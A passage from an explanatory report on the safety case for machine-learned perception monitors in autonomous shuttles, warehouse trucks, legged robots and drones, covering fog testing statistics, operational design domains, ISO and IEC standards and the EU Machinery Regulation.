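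The trials must also include the kinds of fog the shuttle will meet on the road. In the patchy-fog example, both programs would fail together about 11 times in 3,000 representative crossings, so the test would almost certainly expose the problem. In uniform fog, they fail together in only 1 crossing in 100,000. A developer who ran all 3,000 crossings in a chamber with evenly spread fog would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing no joint failures, and could approve a shuttle that fails almost four times as often on the road as the limit allows.

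The trials must also be independent, and successive frames are not. Separate crossings are closer to independent, but they may still share the same fog. Suppose the developer records 500 crossings on each of six foggy mornings, and failures depend entirely on the type of fog that morning. The developer then has only six trials and, even if all six succeed, cannot rule out failures on 39 per cent of foggy mornings.

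If the shuttle makes 30 crossings an hour, 3,000 foggy crossings take 100 hours. A shuttle that operates ten hours a day, with fog 5 per cent of the time, would need 200 days to complete them. Ten shuttles on the same route would finish in 20 days, but the evidence would be weaker because they would share the same few periods of fog.

Such a test falls far short of supporting the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Supporting it directly would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than eight years for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles operating ten hours a day.

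The developer can instead argue that few false safe verdicts lead to deaths. At 30 crossings an hour, 25 unwarned false safe verdicts per million crossings means 0.00075 per hour. To stay within the 10⁻⁷ allowance, no more than about 1 in 7,500 of these verdicts can end in a death, even if no other hazard uses any of the allowance. In the patchy-fog case, the limit is about 1 in 56,000. A slow shuttle might achieve this, since someone 0.9 m away is usually in no immediate danger, but the developer would need separate evidence about speeds, braking and injuries.

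### Leaving fog out of the ODD

The developer could avoid much of this work by excluding fog from the ODD. EU law allows this because the manufacturer sets the ODD. The operator would then cancel trips when visibility was below, say, 300 m, much as Waymo has suspended service before storms.

A shuttle whose operating conditions exclude fog still needs a way to recognise fog and stop safely, because it may set out in clear air and meet fog during the trip. A developer who excludes fog may also have collected little data in it. The monitor would then be least reliable in fog, when the shuttle depends on it to stop safely.

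The exclusion might still greatly reduce the number of crossings affected by fog. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each trip includes ten crossings, the operator never sends a shuttle into existing fog, and fog forms during 1 trip in 500, on average halfway through. A million crossings make 100,000 trips, so fog forms during 200 of them and affects 1,000 crossings, compared with 50,000 when the shuttle operated in all fog.

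With the same patchy fog as before, even if each affected shuttle finished its trip, there would be about 4 unwarned false safe verdicts per million crossings instead of 187. If the detector missed the fog whenever the monitor was wrong, there would be 10. Even with no warnings, the monitor's false safe rate would have to rise from 1 to 5 per cent to reach the permitted 50. Narrowing the ODD is therefore a strong measure even when the fog detector is poor, because it reduces exposure without relying on the detector and monitor to fail independently. But it depends on the operator's check before departure. If that check missed just 2 per cent of foggy trips, the number of foggy crossings would double.

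The operator then loses about one trip in twenty, and some shuttles will have to stop on the road. A stationary shuttle in thick fog is a hazard because a driver behind may see it too late to stop. Braking from 60 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about 35 m.

Speed limits that depend on visibility could reduce the number of stops. The EU regulation allows a vehicle to restrict its speed temporarily as it approaches an ODD boundary. The shuttle might run normally above 300 m visibility, slow to 20 km/h between 300 and 100 m while it heads for a lay-by, and stop below 100 m. If visibility took three minutes to fall from 300 to 100 m, the shuttle could travel 1 km in that time. It would not have that time if it met a sudden bank of fog, so the route would need enough safe stopping places near rivers and other places where fog is likely.

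The developer should therefore calibrate and test the monitor in thicker fog than the ODD permits. Regular service in fog at 100 m visibility would require evidence about thousands of crossings. If the shuttle meets such fog only while looking for a place to stop, the developer has to show that it stays safe for a few minutes at low speed, which is much easier.

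## What standards for mobile robots require

A driverless truck in a warehouse can usually stop where it is without endangering anyone. This makes its safety argument much simpler than a road vehicle's, and manufacturers commonly take advantage of this to leave machine learning out of the argument entirely.

The truck usually has two sets of sensors. Cameras and neural networks may help it navigate and recognise pallets, but they stay outside the safety function, the part of the machine that engineers rely on to prevent injuries. A certified protective device, usually a safety laser scanner, performs that function. The scanner sweeps a beam horizontally near the floor and stops the truck if anything enters a set zone. If a network mistakes a person for empty floor, the scanner still detects the person's legs and stops the truck.

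The zone must be longer than the stopping distance. Suppose a truck travels at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to start braking and then slows at 1 m/s². It covers 0.45 m before it brakes and 1.13 m while braking, so the zone must reach at least 1.6 m ahead, plus an allowance for worn brakes and measurement error.

Fog has little effect on a beam over such a short distance. At 100 m visibility, a pulse that travels 2 m to a person and back keeps about 89 per cent of its clear-air strength. Droplets or dust close to the scanner are more likely to cause a false alarm by reflecting the beam. Safety scanners also typically stop the truck if their front window gets too dirty. Bad conditions therefore tend to delay the operator rather than cause false safe verdicts.

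### What a performance level measures

ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related control systems, grades safety functions from performance level a, the least demanding, to e. At level d, the usual level for detecting people around driverless trucks, the average chance of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour, which is equivalent to an average of less than one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous running.

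Engineers calculate this figure from how often components break, whether a second channel can take over, and how many faults the self-tests catch. The standard also requires measures against design mistakes, which the figure does not cover.

A learned camera monitor fits this scheme poorly because it can fail even when all its parts work, as can the systems ISO 21448 covers. In that case, a self-test finds no fault, and a second computer running the same network makes the same error.

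The earlier shuttle example allowed 0.00075 unwarned false safe verdicts per hour, which is 750 times the upper limit for performance level d. The comparison is rough because performance levels do not count such errors. To show by testing alone that these errors stay below that limit, a developer would need about three million hours without one, in representative weather and light.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives guidance on AI in safety functions but sets no requirements. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety software company, describes it as the first basis for developing and controlling such functions.

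### Fog, dust and light in four standards

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, sell the full texts of their standards. The free summaries and previews show what each standard covers but few of its limits or test values.

ISO's *Industrial trucks. Safety requirements and verification* (ISO 3691-4, 2023) is the current standard for driverless trucks. According to a summary by ANSI, the American standards institute, the brakes should engage automatically if the truck loses power or control of its speed or steering. They should also be able to stop the truck within the manufacturer's specified range for detecting people.

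The braking rule also matters in fog, which the summary does not mention. A scanner has a fixed range that a manufacturer can specify, but a camera network's range shrinks when, for instance, mist forms at the door of a cold store. If it shrank to 1 m, the truck in the example would have to slow to about 1.1 m/s. The manufacturer would therefore have to specify the shortest range the network might have, or find a reliable way to measure the range as the truck runs.

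IEC TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019), a technical specification for sensors that protect people, deals more directly with the environment. It defines indoor and outdoor influences on how dependably a sensor detects someone, and includes tests for them. According to a preview from BSI, the British standards body, the specification links classes of sensor performance to the existing performance levels. In public places, the sensor may also have to detect wheelchairs and walking sticks. A companion document, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), gives guidance on algorithms, the materials of the objects a sensor must detect, and interference from other objects nearby.

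This approach suits a learned monitor better than a performance level alone, because it involves testing detection in stated conditions. A developer could claim that a camera detects an adult in dark clothing 3 m away when visibility is 100 m, and then test that claim. The specification does not cover arguments from past use, which another IEC standard allows as "proven in use". This omission is probably wise for a learned monitor, because incorrect "safe" outputs usually leave no trace in the log.

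The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which covers service robots, lists hazardous environmental conditions and incorrect autonomous decisions among the dangers a developer must consider. That edition was still current in June 2026, when its replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, was at the final-draft stage. An earlier draft of the replacement, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), set no requirements for service robots in road traffic. A delivery robot could therefore meet such a standard on the pavement and still need a separate safety argument for crossing roads.

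A farming standard, ISO 18497-2, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), has the clearest treatment of fog. It replaced part of a 2018 standard and covers systems that protect people and obstacles from automated farm machines. It does not apply to forestry or public roads. It requires designers to prevent four errors: failing to detect a person or obstacle, detecting it late, misclassifying it, and misjudging its location.

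The standard lists typical causes for each error, and fog and dust appear throughout. They can hide a person completely, or blur the person's edges so that the machine misclassifies the person or puts them in the wrong place. Other causes of missed or late detection include low sun, shadows, dust on the sensor, and other programs that slow down the processor. The standard also lists "inadequate model" as a cause of misclassification, and gives training and validation as examples of where the fault may lie. These causes closely match the ways a predicate monitor can fail.

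ISO acknowledges in the same document that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions. It therefore wants both the manufacturer and the operator to know the limits, and suggests combining sensors with different weaknesses. An annex on detection performance is informative, meaning it gives guidance but sets no pass mark.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers warehouse trucks, many service robots and much outdoor machinery. Separate laws cover cars and most farm tractors.

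Under this regulation, an autonomous mobile machine must work inside a protected zone, detect people, domestic animals and obstacles near it, or do both. Its protective devices "shall remain fully effective or give a stop command". This rule is hard for a learned monitor to satisfy in fog, because the monitor must stop the machine when its own estimates become unreliable, and the experiments on shift detectors show that this moment is difficult to recognise.

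If a machine has a remote supervisor, that person must receive a complete and accurate view of its movements, which heavily compressed video might not provide. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must still perform its safety functions by itself, so the safety of someone in its path should never depend only on a supervisor watching delayed or blurred video.

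The regulation was amended in July 2026 by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that simplifies several digital rules.

 

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by a French workplace safety body, the amendment removes the technical duties for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must add equivalent duties to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. One example EUROGIP gives of such AI is a vision system that detects humans. The general safety requirements will still apply to these systems from January 2027, well before the detailed AI requirements.

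### Does a frozen monitor count as self-evolving?

The regulation requires manufacturers to involve a notified body in approving safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A notified body is an independent organisation that EU countries authorise to assess products. The same requirement applies to a self-evolving safety system built into a machine, but *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, limits the assessment to that system.

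A monitor like the crossroad one does not change after training. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unsettled whether the term covers such a monitor. Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the monitor's behaviour was learned and is hard to predict, even if learning has stopped. Intertek sells testing services, so it has a commercial interest in this broad reading.

The regulation's wording gives some support to a narrower reading. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen network does not evolve after sale. But one of the regulation's grounds for strict assessment is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and that uncertainty applies to frozen networks too.

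The Commission's official guide may clarify the matter but will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, four chapters were ready by November 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

The practical effect of this dispute depends on whether the manufacturer sells the monitor separately. Ordinary devices for detecting people are on a different list. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, notes in draft minutes that manufacturers can approve products on that list themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as meeting its requirements. No such standard exists yet for AI in machinery, so a company that sells a frozen monitor as a separate product would probably need a notified body under either reading.

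The regulation defines a safety component as something a company places on the market independently. Under the narrow reading, a frozen monitor that a manufacturer builds into its own robot might therefore be on neither list, and the manufacturer could then assess it without an outside body. Until the guide settles the question, planning for an outside assessment is safer.

Industry and trade unions have disagreed about these rules. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four manufacturers' associations asked to delay them until at least 24 months after the guidance is completed, because the meaning of "self-evolving" was unclear. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay and called independent assessment crucial. The associations dropped the request in March 2026 without giving a reason.

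### Adding stops or cancelling them

Supporters of learned monitors in the safety function point out that a scanner's beam covers only one plane near the floor, so it can miss a load that sticks out at chest height or someone leaning into the truck's path from a platform. A scanner also cannot distinguish a person from a pallet. A learned monitor using camera images can recognise both, and could in principle predict that a worker is about to step out from behind a shelf.

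Critics reply that nobody knows how often the network fails in conditions it has not encountered. A scanner measures distance directly, and its makers can test it against targets of known size and darkness. A network's errors also depend on its training images. In the earlier experiments, coverage fell from 90 per cent to below 40 per cent in severe artificial fog.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the monitor may only add stops or may also cancel them. Suppose a truck has a scanner that stops it for people and objects. A monitor that only adds stops cannot make the scanner less effective. If the monitor misses someone in fog, the truck is as safe as it was without the monitor, provided nobody has started to rely on the monitor.

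A monitor that cancels stops for pallets could save the operator up to 190 interruptions a day. But if it mistakes 1 per cent of people for pallets, it will release the truck towards a person about once every ten days. If haze or a dirty lens raises that rate to 20 per cent, this will happen twice a day.

The evidence so far supports letting learned monitors add stops but not letting them cancel a scanner's stops, except perhaps in a closed building with steady lighting, where conditions can stay close to those in the calibration set. Even a monitor that only adds stops may legally count as a safety function if the manufacturer's risk assessment relies on it, for example to protect people from overhanging loads.

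### When stopping is dangerous

All these arrangements rely on the machine being safe once it has stopped. That is largely true of a warehouse truck, though it can still block a fire exit or shed a badly stacked load. It is much less true of machines that need power to stay upright or in the air.

| Machine | If the motors lose power | What a controlled stop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse truck | The brakes engage and hold it in place | Working brakes and a secure load |
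| Legged robot on stairs | It may collapse and fall on someone below | Motor power, balance and a firm foothold |
| Drone 20 m up | It falls for 2 seconds and lands at about 70 km/h | Motor power, a position estimate and a clear place to land |

A legged robot that receives a stop command in mid-stride has to finish the step before it can stand still or lower its body. On stairs, it needs to know where the next stair is, but its monitor may have raised the alarm because darkness or sensor noise made the stairs hard to see. The monitor should therefore raise the alarm before the robot starts to climb, or early enough for the robot to rely on stairs it has already mapped.

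A drone can hover as a fallback, but only until its battery runs low. Many drones use a downward-facing camera to hold their position when satellite signals are weak, so fog or darkness can disable the monitor and the fallback at the same time. A safer design would use a separate height sensor and landing sites that the operator has checked in advance. Standards for ground robots offer little guidance on these problems, and most aircraft fall under aviation law rather than the Machinery Regulation.

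The consequences of a false alarm also differ. A false alarm usually causes a short delay for a warehouse truck, but it may force a drone to make an unplanned landing near people. Suppose such a landing injures someone once in 1,000 times, while ignoring a correct alarm injures someone once in 100 times. Landing at every alarm then reduces injuries only if more than 10 per cent of alarms are correct. In the earlier example with rare failures, only 6 per cent of the alarms from Priyadershi and Frtunikj's check were correct, so a drone that landed at every alarm would injure more people than one that ignored them all.
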